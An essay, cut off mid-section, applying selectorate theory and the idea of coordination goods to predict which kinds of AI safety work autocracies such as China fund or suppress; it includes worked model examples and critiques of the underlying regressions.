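# Coordination goods, core public goods and control-oriented AI safety in autocracies

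## The question and the political theory behind it

A public good, in political scientists' loose sense, is something a government provides that benefits everyone in the country, such as a free press, the right to assemble, clean water or primary health care. Some of these, like a free press and the right to assemble, also make it easier for citizens to organise against their rulers, and political scientists call them coordination goods. Clean water does almost nothing for an opposition, so it is an ordinary public good. According to one well-known argument, autocrats restrict coordination goods and supply ordinary public goods, sometimes generously. AI safety, the work of keeping artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, also benefits the public. The question is which kinds of safety work an autocrat would pay for and which an autocrat would stop.

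Suppose a company has built a new AI model, and a test shows that the model will help a user plan an attack on a power grid. In one version, the company runs the test itself and reports the result only to a regulator. The regulator orders a fix, the company makes it, and the public never hears about the flaw. In another version, outside researchers run the same test and publish an audit that names the company and the officials who approved the model for release.

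The private report and the audit find the same flaw, and either can get it fixed. The audit may do more good, because other developers can learn from it and the company's managers cannot quietly ignore it. But the private report has almost no downside for the ruler, since it teaches officials about a powerful technology and the firm that makes it. The audit also gives everyone else that knowledge, along with the names of the officials who got it wrong. One might guess that an autocrat would fund the report and shut down the audit. Part of the reason for expecting this comes from selectorate theory, an account of how rulers keep power that four political scientists at American universities developed around 2000.

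### Public goods and private goods

The theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office, and that they spend public money on public and private goods with that aim. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, count national security, property rights, the rule of law, individual liberties, public health and education as public goods, because the whole society enjoys them. Private goods go only to people the leader picks. They can be cash, a business licence that a rival firm cannot get, a job for a nephew or a promise that the police will look away.

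Most policies provide both public and private benefits. Defence spending protects everyone from invasion, but it also pays contractors. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that rulers who depend on few supporters spend more of the defence budget on bloated contracts for cronies and luxuries for officers. The same could easily happen with AI safety. A state testing programme might make models safer for the whole population while the contract to run the tests goes to a minister's friends.

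For the report and the audit, the weakness of the 2001 list is that it also places individual liberties beside public health, as though a ruler had the same reasons to supply both.

### Residents, selectorate, winning coalition, leader

Selectorate theory sorts the people of a country into four nested groups. The residents are everyone who lives there. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The innermost group is the leadership, which may be one person or a few people.

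Selectorates and winning coalitions vary enormously in size. When Richard I of England died in 1199, only 197 barons and the pope had a say in who succeeded him, so the selectorate had 198 members. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, so the selectorate was huge, but Hussein relied on the Republican Guard and a clan of close relatives to stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put the coalition of a directly elected president at about half the selectorate. A prime minister in a British-style parliament can win with a quarter, since half the voters in half the districts are enough.

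In a one-party state, everyone may have a vote on paper while only party members have any real influence over who leads. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, distinguish the nominal selectorate, who have a legal say, from the true selectorate, who have a prominent role in the choice. They suggest that in one-party states the true selectorate may be the ruling party's membership. On that reading, China's true selectorate is roughly the Communist Party, and its winning coalition is a far smaller group near the top of the party, the army and the state, though outsiders can only guess its size.

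### Why a large coalition makes private rewards dear

The core of the theory is a piece of arithmetic. In the version that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, set out, a leader provides an amount *g* of public goods at a price of *p* per unit, and gives each member of the winning coalition an amount *z* of private goods at a price of 1 per unit. With *W* members in the coalition, the bill is

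*pg* + *Wz*

The number of supporters appears only in the second term. A sewer system costs the same whether the leader needs to please fifty people or five million. But each extra supporter needs a separate private reward, so coalition size works as the price of private goods.

Suppose, for illustration, that a clean-water programme costs $100 million and that each member of the ruler's coalition would be just as happy with $10,000 in cash. A ruler with 500 essential supporters can buy their support for $5 million, a twentieth of the programme's cost. With 10,000 supporters, the two options cost the same. With a million, the cash would come to $10 billion, a hundred times the programme's cost, so the ruler builds the waterworks. The ruler is no more benevolent in the last case than in the first, but residents outside the coalition get clean water instead of nothing, even though the ruler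 still doesn't need their support.

In the full model rulers do not flip from all cash to all water, because people value each extra unit of anything less than the one before. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith capture this by making a supporter's satisfaction the square root of *g* plus the square root of *z*. If a leader has to give each supporter a set amount of satisfaction as cheaply as possible, a little calculus gives the best mix:

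*g*/*z* = (*W*/*p*)²

Doubling the coalition quadruples the ratio of public to private goods. This simple form leaves out taxes. Healthy and educated people earn more, so public goods such as health care and schooling recover part of their cost through tax revenue. A ruler who relies on taxes therefore has some reason to supply them even with a tiny coalition.

Leaders can freely use whatever they do not have to spend on staying in power, so it matters how little it takes to keep supporters loyal. A challenger can offer a member of the current coalition a great deal today, but cannot credibly promise to keep that person on after taking power. In the model, the chance of a lasting place is *W* divided by the size of the selectorate, *S*. That chance is 1 in 2,000 for a defector in a system with 500 essential supporters and a selectorate of a million. It is about 1 in 2 for a voter who switches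 sides in a presidential democracy, who also has less to lose because public goods reach everyone. Autocrats with small coalitions and large selectorates can therefore keep their supporters for relatively little and stay in power despite a good deal of bad government.

These patterns are meant as central tendencies, so a few counterexamples would not refute the theory. The statistical evidence is more contested. Clarke and Stone (2008) argue in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the original tests suffer from omitted variable bias, so they may attribute to coalition size effects that belong to democracy more broadly. Most of the theory's important findings do not hold once Clarke and Stone control for democracy. This seriously weakens the claim that coalition size in particular explains the patterns. It matters less for comparing China with established democracies, which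 are far apart on both measures, than it would for countries in between.

The arithmetic alone doesn't explain why many autocracies run decent schools and clinics while jailing journalists. It implies that an autocrat should provide little of either the private report or the published audit, because safer AI is a public good in both cases. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2005), in *Development and Democracy*, explain why autocrats provide some public goods and suppress others by separating coordination goods from the rest. If they are right, it matters both how much safety a piece of safety work provides and what it lets citizens do together.

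### What AI safety covers

The question concerns four kinds of harm. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system for fraud, a cyberattack or help with a weapon. Accidents are unintended, as when a system invents a fact that a doctor relies on, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breaks something before a human can step in. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Harmful content is output that does damage by being seen or shared, such as fake intimate images.

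This is close to how international experts divide the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts loss of control as a malfunction. Its systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's ability to think for themselves, which are real concerns but mostly lie outside the four harms above. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, was written by a group of Chinese researchers, with a Cambridge academic among the co-leads. It has five headings: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks, the last of which includes loss of control.

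So there is much agreement about what could go wrong. Political interests can most easily shape the rules on harmful content. A rule against faked videos protects people from fraud, but a government that decides what counts as fake or harmful can also use it against its critics. An autocrat may want content controls for both reasons, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which matters more.

### Why China is the main case

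China has both leading AI models and extensive binding rules on AI, covering content, registration and reporting. Few countries have both. Answering the question requires both, because a government gives up little by regulating strictly if it has no serious AI industry, and it is hard to tell what kind of safety a government prefers if it has hardly any rules.

Estimates of how far China trails the AI frontier vary. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. The German broadcaster DW (2026) wrote later in the year that China's lag behind the United States had shrunk from as much as five years to just a few months. The newest figures come from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026),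 an account on a Chinese news site, Chinese developers made most of the platform's most popular open models, which anyone can download. Leading open models matched the best closed ones on some benchmarks two to five months later, and in some uses cost about a tenth as much to run. These estimates cover different models and tests, so they do not really conflict. By any of them, Chinese developers are building systems powerful enough to pose real safety problems.

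Evidence from one country cannot answer the question, however. If China has little independent auditing, the reason could be autocracy or the youth of the field. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Because weak accountability is common, a gap in China is evidence about autocracy only if comparable democracies do not have the same gap.

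### The two predictions

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs wrote in 2005 and had nothing to say about AI. Extending their argument to AI safety gives two predictions.

The first prediction is that autocrats readily supply control-oriented AI safety, which gives its findings and powers to the state. It includes content rules, registration of models, state testing, and reports to regulators like the one in the opening example. Such work can protect the public, and it gives officials more information about AI companies without revealing more about officials to citizens. The prediction would be doubtful if autocratic governments with capable AI industries left these measures weak or unfunded. Finding that the measures exist supports it only modestly, since elected governments also like to receive confidential reports.

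The second prediction is that autocrats suppress independent scrutiny, in which people whom neither the developer nor the government can silence examine AI systems and make the results public. Evidence for this is harder to get. A country may have no independent auditors because the police closed them down, because researchers saw what happened to others and chose safer topics, or because nobody had the money and computers. Only the first two reasons are suppression. An autocracy in which outsiders regularly published audits like the one in the example and kept their jobs would be strong evidence against the prediction.

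That audit named both a company and the officials who approved its model. A ruler might tolerate or even welcome the exposure of a careless company but still punish anyone who published the officials' names. A country could therefore have many published tests of AI models but very little scrutiny of the people who regulate them.

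## What makes a public good a coordination good

In 2005 Bueno de Mesquita and Downs defined coordination goods as public goods that greatly affect how well a ruler's opponents can coordinate but have little effect on economic growth. A good can meet either condition without the other. For example, a university might meet only the first, because it helps both the opposition and the economy, while a war memorial probably meets only the second, because it helps neither.

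### What an opposition has to do

Political scientists use the term strategic coordination for the things people must do together to win power. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs list spreading information, recruiting and organising members, choosing leaders, and planning strategy. Even a million people who privately despise their president pose little threat if each thinks the others are content and nobody has set a time and place to protest.

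Economic growth normally makes coordination easier. People move to cities, communication improves and more young people get an education, so an opposition has more people to recruit and can reach them more easily. This is one traditional reason for expecting countries to become more democratic as they get richer.

But the economy also depends on phones, roads and graduates. An autocrat who wants growth without an opposition has to make political coordination difficult while keeping economic coordination easy. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, many governments in Asia and Africa suppressed both kinds until the 1980s and damaged their economies. Governments in China, Russia and Vietnam later learned to suppress coordination more selectively. Around 2005, for example, China forced Microsoft to block words such as "freedom" and "democracy" in its blogging software, though bloggers could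 presumably still write about nonpolitical subjects such as share prices.

### Four coordination goods and four ordinary ones

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs name four coordination goods: political rights, wider human rights, press freedom and accessible higher education.

Political rights, which are clearly useful to an opposition, are free speech and the rights to organise and to demonstrate peacefully. The wider human rights include freedom from arbitrary arrest and physical abuse, freedom from discrimination by religion, race, ethnicity or sex, and the right to travel at home and abroad. These matter because police who can jail an organiser without charge can stop that person's work and deter others from taking it over. Religious freedom matters because a congregation has a leader, members and regular meetings, which are much of what a political movement needs. Vietnam branded the leaders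 of unauthorised religious groups, including Mennonites and some Buddhists, as subversives.

A free press lets groups that have never met discover that they want the same thing. In December 2004 Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, pushed through a law that let him ban news reports of violent protests, so people in one city might never learn that people in another were already protesting. Higher education teaches people to communicate and organise, and produces potential leaders who could become rivals to the ruler.

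Most of these goods are cheap. To supply free speech, a government mainly has to leave people alone, though it may also have to protect an unpopular minority, license radio frequencies or translate official documents into regional languages. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs reject some autocrats' claim that they cannot afford coordination goods, arguing that these generally cost no more than other public goods and far less than defence or transport. Suppressing them can cost more than supplying them, since the government has to pay for police, radio jamming and its own propaganda. Their argument is much stronger for free speech than for universities, which need buildings and professors.

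They put public transport, health care, primary education and national defence on the other list. A ruler who cuts these goods risks hurting the economy and angering the public. They concede that most public goods help an opposition at least a little. Healthy people can march further, and people who learned to read at primary school can read a leaflet. So even in the original article, the line between the two lists depends on how much a good helps the opposition.

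### The trouble with "core public goods"

Most people would take "core public goods" to mean the basic things any government should provide. *A Politics of Public Goods*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, uses the phrase in roughly this way. Its examples are national defence, public statistics and the findings of basic science.

In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the same phrase, "core public goods", for free assembly, a free press, free speech and transparent government. They leave out public health because, though valuable, it does little to help mass movements organise. A reader who missed this definition would get their results backwards. When they report that some autocrats cut core public goods, they mean restrictions on things like the press, and health clinics may have been unaffected. Their companion paper,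 *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, uses a much clearer term for the same things, "coordination goods".

The list of coordination goods has also changed. In *Political Life Cycles* (January 2026), Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita describe these goods as "relatively costless to provide" and give assembly, press and speech as examples. They group access to education with public goods in general.

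| Work | Label | Goods on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, 2005 | Coordination goods | Political rights, wider human rights, press freedom, accessible higher education |
| Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, *Political Survival* | Core public goods | Free assembly, free press, free speech, transparent government |
| Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, *Leader Survival* | Coordination goods | Free assembly, free press, transparency, easy communication |
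| Melnick and colleagues, 2026 | Coordination goods | Free assembly, free press, free speech |

Assembly and the press are on every list, if one counts assembly as a political right. Higher education is only on the first.

Such a list is also hard to turn into numbers. In *Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith combine four measures for each country and year: a civil liberties score from the monitoring group Freedom House, the number of radios per 1,000 people, the number of general strikes, and whether an international dataset has a figure for the government's tax revenue. Radios that pick up only the state station raise a country's score but do not help anyone organise a protest. General strikes are an odd measure of the goods that make coordination possible, because a strike is itself an act of coordination. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also count strikes as a sign that a ruler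 faces a revolutionary threat. They get similar results with the civil liberties score alone, so the radio and strike measures probably do not explain their findings.

### Does restriction cost growth?

The economic condition is harder to defend than the political one. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs found that countries could sustain significant growth while suppressing coordination goods, except at the highest levels of income. In *Leader Survival*, however, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say that suppression lowers productivity by making it harder for people to coordinate economically as well as politically. This is plausible, because a censored press may be bad at reporting what traders and investors want to know, such as prices in other towns or which bank is about to fail.

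The two positions are closer than they look, because an economy can keep growing under restrictions that substantially reduce income. Suppose a country would grow by 7 per cent a year with a free press and by 6 per cent without one. After twenty years, its economy would be 3.9 times its original size with a free press and 3.2 times without one. Most people would call the censored country a success, but it would be about a sixth poorer than it would have been with a free press.

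The size of the loss is unclear. In the later papers, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume the fall in productivity in their formal model and do not measure it. The exception for the richest countries may mean that restriction causes a larger loss once an economy depends heavily on information and skilled people, but that is a guess.

A more basic problem is that the economic condition describes what makes a good attractive to restrict. If coordination goods are, by definition, things an autocrat can suppress without much economic damage, it is unsurprising that autocrats suppress them. The condition also excludes goods that are vital to both the opposition and the economy, and those goods present a ruler with the hardest choice.

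It is better to define a coordination good by the political condition alone and to treat the economic cost of restricting it as a separate fact that helps predict what a ruler will do. The later papers more or less take this approach.

### Universities and schools

Higher education fits the 2005 definition badly because a modern economy needs it. A country cannot run power stations or hospitals without graduates, and people who study engineering also learn to write, argue and work in groups. South Korea's military rulers expanded the universities as they industrialised the country. In 1987, students and urban professionals protested and forced the government to accept direct presidential elections.

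A ruler can try to train engineers without also producing dissidents by controlling what universities teach. Hungary's government, for instance, prohibited gender studies. A commentator in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) warns that giving up one such subject will not protect the rest of a university, because aspiring autocrats cannot tolerate independent institutions where an opposition might talk openly and coordinate. If this is right, a university's independence matters more than its syllabus, and an engineering faculty with free discussion could be more useful to an opposition than a politics faculty under party control. I doubt that any ruler can completely separate technical education from political discussion, since students who live together will talk about politics whatever they study.

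Who has access also matters. Melnick and colleagues point out that a government can spend its education budget on schooling for everyone or on sending the children of the elite to study abroad, which is a private good.

Primary education is listed as an ordinary public good, but it can also help either a ruler or the opposition. *Why Some Dictators Build Schools — and Others Don't* (Iritani 2021) describes research by the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Bryony Reich, who argue that authoritarian rulers who feel threatened by unrest use mass primary schooling to control the population by making it more alike. Such schools teach children to read, which lets them read banned leaflets, but may also teach them to distrust the people who wrote the leaflets.

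### Roads and mobile networks

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the example of someone who would gladly join an anti-government demonstration in a neighbouring town but cannot because they have not heard about it or have no way of getting there. A road can matter as much to this person as a newspaper. However, the road is of little use without the news, and riot police can travel on it too.

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs class public transport as an ordinary public good and the right to travel as a coordination good, although a protester may need both to reach a march. A ruler can easily provide transport while restricting travel. The government can build a motorway and then, on the day of the march, set up a checkpoint that lets lorries through but stops protesters.

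A mobile network is similar, except that the checkpoint can be permanent and almost invisible. Farmers use the network to compare prices, and protesters use it to agree on a meeting place. If the government switches off the whole network, it stops both groups and does heavy economic damage. If it filters messages or makes everyone register a SIM card under their real name, it causes serious trouble for the protesters and barely affects the farmers. The network may even help the ruler more than the opposition if the police can use it to find the organisers.

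The same phone masts can be a strong coordination good in one country and a weak one in another, and new filtering technology can make them a weaker one even if the masts themselves don't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* says the boundaries of the wider category of public goods also shift with technology, values and tastes.

### Pollution readings and health statistics

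Suppose a city puts air pollution readings online every hour. Parents can use them to decide whether their children should play outside. Everyone also sees the same readings at the same time and knows that their neighbours have seen them too. Someone who had kept quiet about the smog may realise that many of their neighbours are just as angry.

The readings help spread information, which is one part of strategic coordination, but they do not provide an opposition with leaders, members or a plan. They are therefore a much weaker coordination good than the right to assemble. They would be stronger if the website named the factory responsible and the official who let it keep running, and weaker if it gave only an annual average for the whole country.

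Rulers can also use public information. *Conflict, Information, and Regime-Change* (SIEP) describes a model in which the same information helps a government aim its policies and helps citizens coordinate a revolt. In the model, rulers who could not adjust their policies in response to the information would all choose censorship. A city government that can reduce air pollution therefore has more reason to publish pollution readings than one that cannot.

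Suppose that clinics count cases of an infectious disease and send the figures only to the health ministry, which sends vaccines to the worst-hit provinces. The public benefits because fewer people fall ill, but it doesn't see the figures. If the ministry also put them on a website, at little extra cost, journalists could ask why one province had so many deaths, and families there could discover how many others had lost someone. Publication changes only who can read the figures, but that is enough to turn an ordinary public good into a coordination good, if a mild one.

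Secrecy may also make the figures less accurate. A governor who wants to hide an outbreak only has to fool the ministry, because no newspaper can compare the official count with the number of funerals. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of recent research, Egorov and Sonin (2026) write that dictators commonly restrict media freedom even though this makes the bureaucracy less efficient. Unreliable health figures would be one example of that inefficiency.

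### Kind or degree

Coordination goods differ from ordinary public goods in degree, although at the extremes this can look like a difference in kind. It is hard to imagine a right to protest that is no use to protesters, or a vaccination programme that brings down a government. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that health measures depended much less on oil and aid revenue than their core public goods did, which gives some statistical support for treating the extremes separately.

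Between the extremes, whether a public good is a coordination good depends mainly on how the government supplies it. A university, a phone network or a set of statistics can help an opposition a lot or hardly at all, depending on who has access to it and what they can do with it without the government's permission. Counting universities or phone masts is a poor way to test whether autocrats restrict coordination goods, because a country can have many of both in forms that are nearly useless to an opposition.

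This flexibility makes it easy to cheat. Whenever a ruler restricts a good, a clever defender of the theory can find some way it might have helped the opposition and count the restriction as evidence for the theory. The only way to prevent this is to judge how much a good would help people organise before looking at how the ruler treated it.

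## When rulers expand public goods and when they restrict them

A ruler who fears a revolt can improve public services, which gives people less to be angry about, or restrict the press and public meetings, which makes it harder for angry people to act together. In *Political Survival* (2009), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith try to work out which response a given ruler will choose. They take the contest between a ruler and a rival from the original selectorate theory and add a revolutionary, who promises residents a more democratic system.

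### The ruler's three constraints

A government cannot spend more than it receives:

*R* + *Ntf*(*g*) ≥ *pg* + *Wz*

The right-hand side is spending on public goods (*g*) and private goods (*z*), as in the original theory. On the left, *R* is free resources, or income that does not depend on citizens' work, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. The other term is revenue from taxing *N* residents at a rate *t* on what each produces, *f*(*g*), which rises with public goods. The ruler keeps any revenue left after the spending.

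The ruler also has to keep the coalition loyal. In the numerical illustration that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give, people care as much about the whole future as about the present period, and a supporter stays loyal if

√*g* + √*z* + (1 − *W*/*S*)√*z* ≥ *B*

Here *B* is the most satisfaction a challenger could offer today by spending the entire budget. The terms √*g* and √*z* are what the supporter gets from the ruler today. The remaining term is the future private rewards a defector would expect to lose, given the *W*/*S* chance of a lasting place under a new ruler.

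In the illustration, all 10,000 residents are in the selectorate. Suppose the ruler needs 100 supporters and supplies 233 units of public goods. A challenger could offer each supporter about 215 units of private goods and more public goods than the ruler supplies, but the ruler can still keep them loyal with about 93 units of private goods each.

Finally, the ruler has to stop everyone else from rebelling. Residents outside the coalition get only public goods, and they rebel if

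chance of success × gain from success > cost of rebelling

Public goods (*g*) reduce the gain from a successful revolt by improving life under the present ruler. But they also make a revolt more likely to succeed, because they include things like a free press and the right to assemble.

In the illustration, rebelling costs 7 units of satisfaction. Putting the published values into the equations gives these results:

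| Public goods supplied | Value of life under the present ruler | Gain if a revolt succeeds | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 233 | 30.5 | 19.9 | 35% | 7.0 |
| 286 | 33.8 | 16.6 | 57% | 9.4 |
| 350 | 37.4 | 13.0 | 79% | 10.3 |
| 465 | 43.1 | 7.3 | 96% | 7.0 |

People rebel when the number of units is between 233 and 465. Below that range, they would gain a lot from a revolution but have little chance of carrying one out. Above it, they would almost certainly succeed but have too little to gain.

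### Which response is cheaper

If rulers had only their coalitions to worry about, those with larger coalitions would supply more public goods. A ruler with 39 supporters would supply 233 units and a ruler with 662 would supply 465. Revolt is a threat only when supply is between these two levels, so only rulers with between 39 and 662 supporters face it. They can prevent it by cutting public goods to 233 units or raising them to 465. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that rulers with coalitions of up to 494 do better by restricting public goods, and those with larger coalitions do better by expanding them.

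Supplying 465 units of public goods instead of 233 costs the ruler an extra 46,400, but it also makes people more productive, which raises tax revenue by 31,500. The net cost is about 14,900, regardless of the coalition's size. Because supporters also benefit from the public goods, the ruler can pay them less in private goods, and this saving grows with the number of supporters.

| Size of coalition | Net cost of the extra public goods | Saving on private rewards | Cheaper response |
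|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14,900 | 5,100 | Restriction |
| 494 | 14,900 | 14,900 | Either |
| 600 | 14,900 | 17,600 | Expansion |

These thresholds are not estimates for any real country. With other values, restriction can be the better response for every coalition that faces a threat.

Either response also makes further change in the same direction easier. When a ruler expands public goods, the public wants more of them while the coalition still wants private rewards, and enlarging the coalition brings what the two groups want closer together. A ruler who restricts public goods has to compensate supporters with private rewards, which makes them more afraid of losing their places but also gives them more to gain from a purge if they survive it. Saddam Hussein carried out such a purge in July 1979, days after becoming president of Iraq. At a meeting of the country's leading officials, he read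 out the names of 68 supposed plotters. Guards took them away one by one, and the officials who remained cheered. The regime later executed 22 of the 68.

### What oil and aid change

In a country with a small coalition, the ruler and a few insiders take most of the money from free resources such as oil. Ordinary people would get much more of it under a government with a large coalition, so these resources increase what they would gain from a revolution. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, revolt therefore becomes a threat at smaller coalition sizes, and the ruler has to cut public goods further to prevent it.

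Restriction also costs a ruler with oil less, because oil income continues when tax revenue falls. In *Leader Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that rulers who depend on taxes usually find restriction unattractive and tend to liberalise under pressure. They cite African examples from the political scientist Nicolas van de Walle. Benin and Zambia became more democratic after international lenders withdrew support during crises, while French money helped the governments of Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire survive without reform.

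### Two kinds of public good

Many autocrats seem to build hospitals while closing newspapers. The model cannot represent this because it has only one public good. The following example, which is invented and does not come from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, treats hospitals and newspapers as separate goods.

Let *h* be the amount of ordinary public goods, such as health care, and *c* the amount of coordination goods, such as press freedom. Both make life better under the present ruler, but only coordination goods help a revolt succeed. The gain from a successful revolt is 20 − *h* − *c*, its chance of success is 0.1 + 0.05*c*, and rebelling lowers a rebel's payoff by 3.

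| Ruler's policy | *h* | *c* | Gain from success | Chance of success | Expected gain | Do people rebel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 6 | 10 | 0.40 | 4.00 | Yes |
| Three more units of *h* | 7 | 6 | 7 | 0.40 | 2.80 | No |
| Three more units of *c* | 4 | 9 | 7 | 0.55 | 3.85 | Yes |
| Four fewer units of *c* | 4 | 2 | 14 | 0.20 | 2.80 | No |

Three more units of health care are enough to prevent the revolt. The same amount of press freedom would please people just as much, but they would still rebel because it also helps them organise. The ruler could satisfy them with press freedom alone, but it would take six more units, and the first of these would raise the expected gain slightly, to 4.05.

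The ruler can also prevent the revolt by taking away four units of coordination goods. People are then much worse off than they would be with the extra health care, but they don't revolt in either case. The ruler's choice depends on the cost of each policy. Hospitals are expensive, while censorship requires paying the police and may also damage the economy. An autocrat can also combine the two policies by building hospitals and closing newspapers.

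The two predictions about AI safety rest on the same reasoning. The example assumes a sharp line between *h* and *c*, which real goods often lack. It therefore shows only that the pattern makes sense, and evidence is needed to establish whether rulers behave this way.

### Does press freedom shorten an autocrat's rule?

For their 2005 essay, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs examined public goods in about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999. They report that press freedom and civil liberties cut an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20 per cent. Other public goods either had no effect on survival or improved it. Autocrats also suppressed coordination goods much more consistently than other public goods. Fidel Castro greatly improved health care in Cuba and Kim Jong Il's government aimed to raise literacy in North Korea above 95 per cent, but neither allowed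 a free press.

Cutting a government's chance of surviving each year by 15 to 20 per cent is a very large effect. A government that would otherwise have a 90 per cent chance of lasting another year would have a 72 to 77 per cent chance with these freedoms. Its chance of lasting five years would fall from 59 per cent to between 19 and 26 per cent.

The essay appeared in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* without tables or a description of the statistical method, so readers cannot check which other differences between countries Bueno de Mesquita and Downs took into account. Cause and effect could also run the other way. A government already close to collapse may be unable to control its newspapers, or may relax censorship to try to calm people down. Press freedom would then be common just before governments fell, even if it did nothing to bring them down.

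### The 2009 regressions

In *Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the narrower claim that free resources lead small-coalition rulers to cut coordination goods when a revolt threatens. They used data on 108 countries from 1972 to 1994 to measure, for each country and year, whether demonstrations, riots, general strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had become more or less common over the previous five years. They looked at the supply of coordination goods five years later, controlling for its starting level, political institutions, oil exports, aid, income and population.

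Where the threat was growing and the coalition was as small as possible, additional oil or aid worth 10 per cent of the economy was associated with a modest fall in coordination goods, of about a fifth of a standard deviation. There was no such association in countries with the largest coalitions, as the theory predicts.

The results are less favourable to the theory in countries where the threat of revolt was shrinking. Free resources should make no difference there, because the ruler has no revolt to prevent. Aid had no clear effect, as expected, but the coefficient for oil was −0.014 per percentage point of the economy, slightly stronger than the −0.010 in countries where the threat was growing. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measured institutions with a standard democracy score instead of coalition size, oil and aid together had a statistically significant effect even without a growing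 threat. So oil seems to go with fewer freedoms in autocracies, but the evidence that rulers cut freedoms *because* they face a growing threat of revolt is weak.

The index of coordination goods has another problem. One of its four parts is whether a dataset has a figure for the government's tax revenue, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use as a sign of transparency. But a government funded by oil may collect very little tax and have no good reason to keep proper records of it, so it could score low even if it hides nothing. Poor or war-torn countries may also lack tax figures because nobody compiled them.

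Counting strikes as both a coordination good and a threat can also distort the results. Suppose a country with no general strikes has ten in one year and then returns to none. The regressions treat it as a country under growing threat. Five years later its supply of coordination goods appears to have fallen, even if the government did nothing. But this distortion would not by itself explain why the fall was larger in countries with oil, and the results for civil liberties alone are similar.

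Measuring the outcome five years later helps with reverse causation, since a newspaper closed in 1985 cannot have caused a riot in 1980. But people may riot in 1980 because they can see that the government is about to become more repressive. Aid is also hard to interpret, because donors choose whom to support. A foreign power might send money to a friendly dictator because a crackdown is coming and the dictator needs help to survive it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith partly address this by using whether a country received aid worth at least 3 per cent of its economy, instead of the exact amount. They get similar results, but donors still choose which countries to help.

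### Who stays in power

In *Leader Survival* (2010), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated how a leader's risk of losing office changes with time in office, *t*. They modeled the risk as proportional to *t*^(*p* − 1), which is constant if *p* is 1 and falls over time if *p* is below 1. They estimated *p* at 0.548 for leaders with the smallest coalitions and 0.991 for those with the largest. After five years in office, a small-coalition leader's risk is therefore less than a sixth of what it was after one month, while a large-coalition leader's risk has hardly fallen.

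This fits the idea that supporters become more loyal once a ruler has settled on a permanent coalition. It also fits simpler explanations, such as that an autocrat who survives the first few months has had time to put relatives in charge of the army.

Protest raised the risk of losing office only for leaders with small coalitions. A rise of one standard deviation in protest over three years increased their risk by about 20 to 30 per cent in most versions of the analysis, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once Bueno de Mesquita and Smith accounted for repression. Additional non-tax revenue worth 10 per cent of the economy cut the risk by about half. The same amount of oil cut it by about a fifth, although neither oil nor aid had a clear effect when the same equation included both.

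Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measure non-tax revenue as government spending minus tax revenue. This difference includes oil income, but it can also include borrowing. Lenders prefer governments they expect to survive, so some of the large apparent benefit of non-tax revenue may come from lenders choosing secure rulers.

The most direct evidence about coordination goods comes from a separate analysis of protest. In countries with the smallest coalitions, a serious earthquake increased protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A one-step improvement in press freedom, from "not free" to "partially free" or from "partially free" to "free", increased protest by slightly more. Neither had a significant effect in countries with large coalitions.

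Earthquakes make a useful comparison because rulers cannot cause or prevent them, so a ruler's plans do not explain a rise in protest after one. But rulers do choose how free the press is, so this comparison does not show that press freedom causes protest. The protest data also come from news reports. When a government stops censoring newspapers, they may report riots they would previously have ignored, making protest seem to rise even if no more people protest. In one of the four versions of the analysis, which compares each country only with itself over time and uses non-tax revenue, the effect of press freedom is less than half as large and not statistically significant.

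The 2010 results support the idea that protest endangers autocrats more than elected leaders, but they are weaker evidence that a free press makes the protest possible.

### Threats that never become revolts

All these studies face the problem that a successful autocrat prevents revolts before anyone can count them. A dictator who arrests every organiser in advance may rule a quiet country and still fear its people. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) try to deal with this by estimating the danger a leader faces instead of waiting for a revolt.

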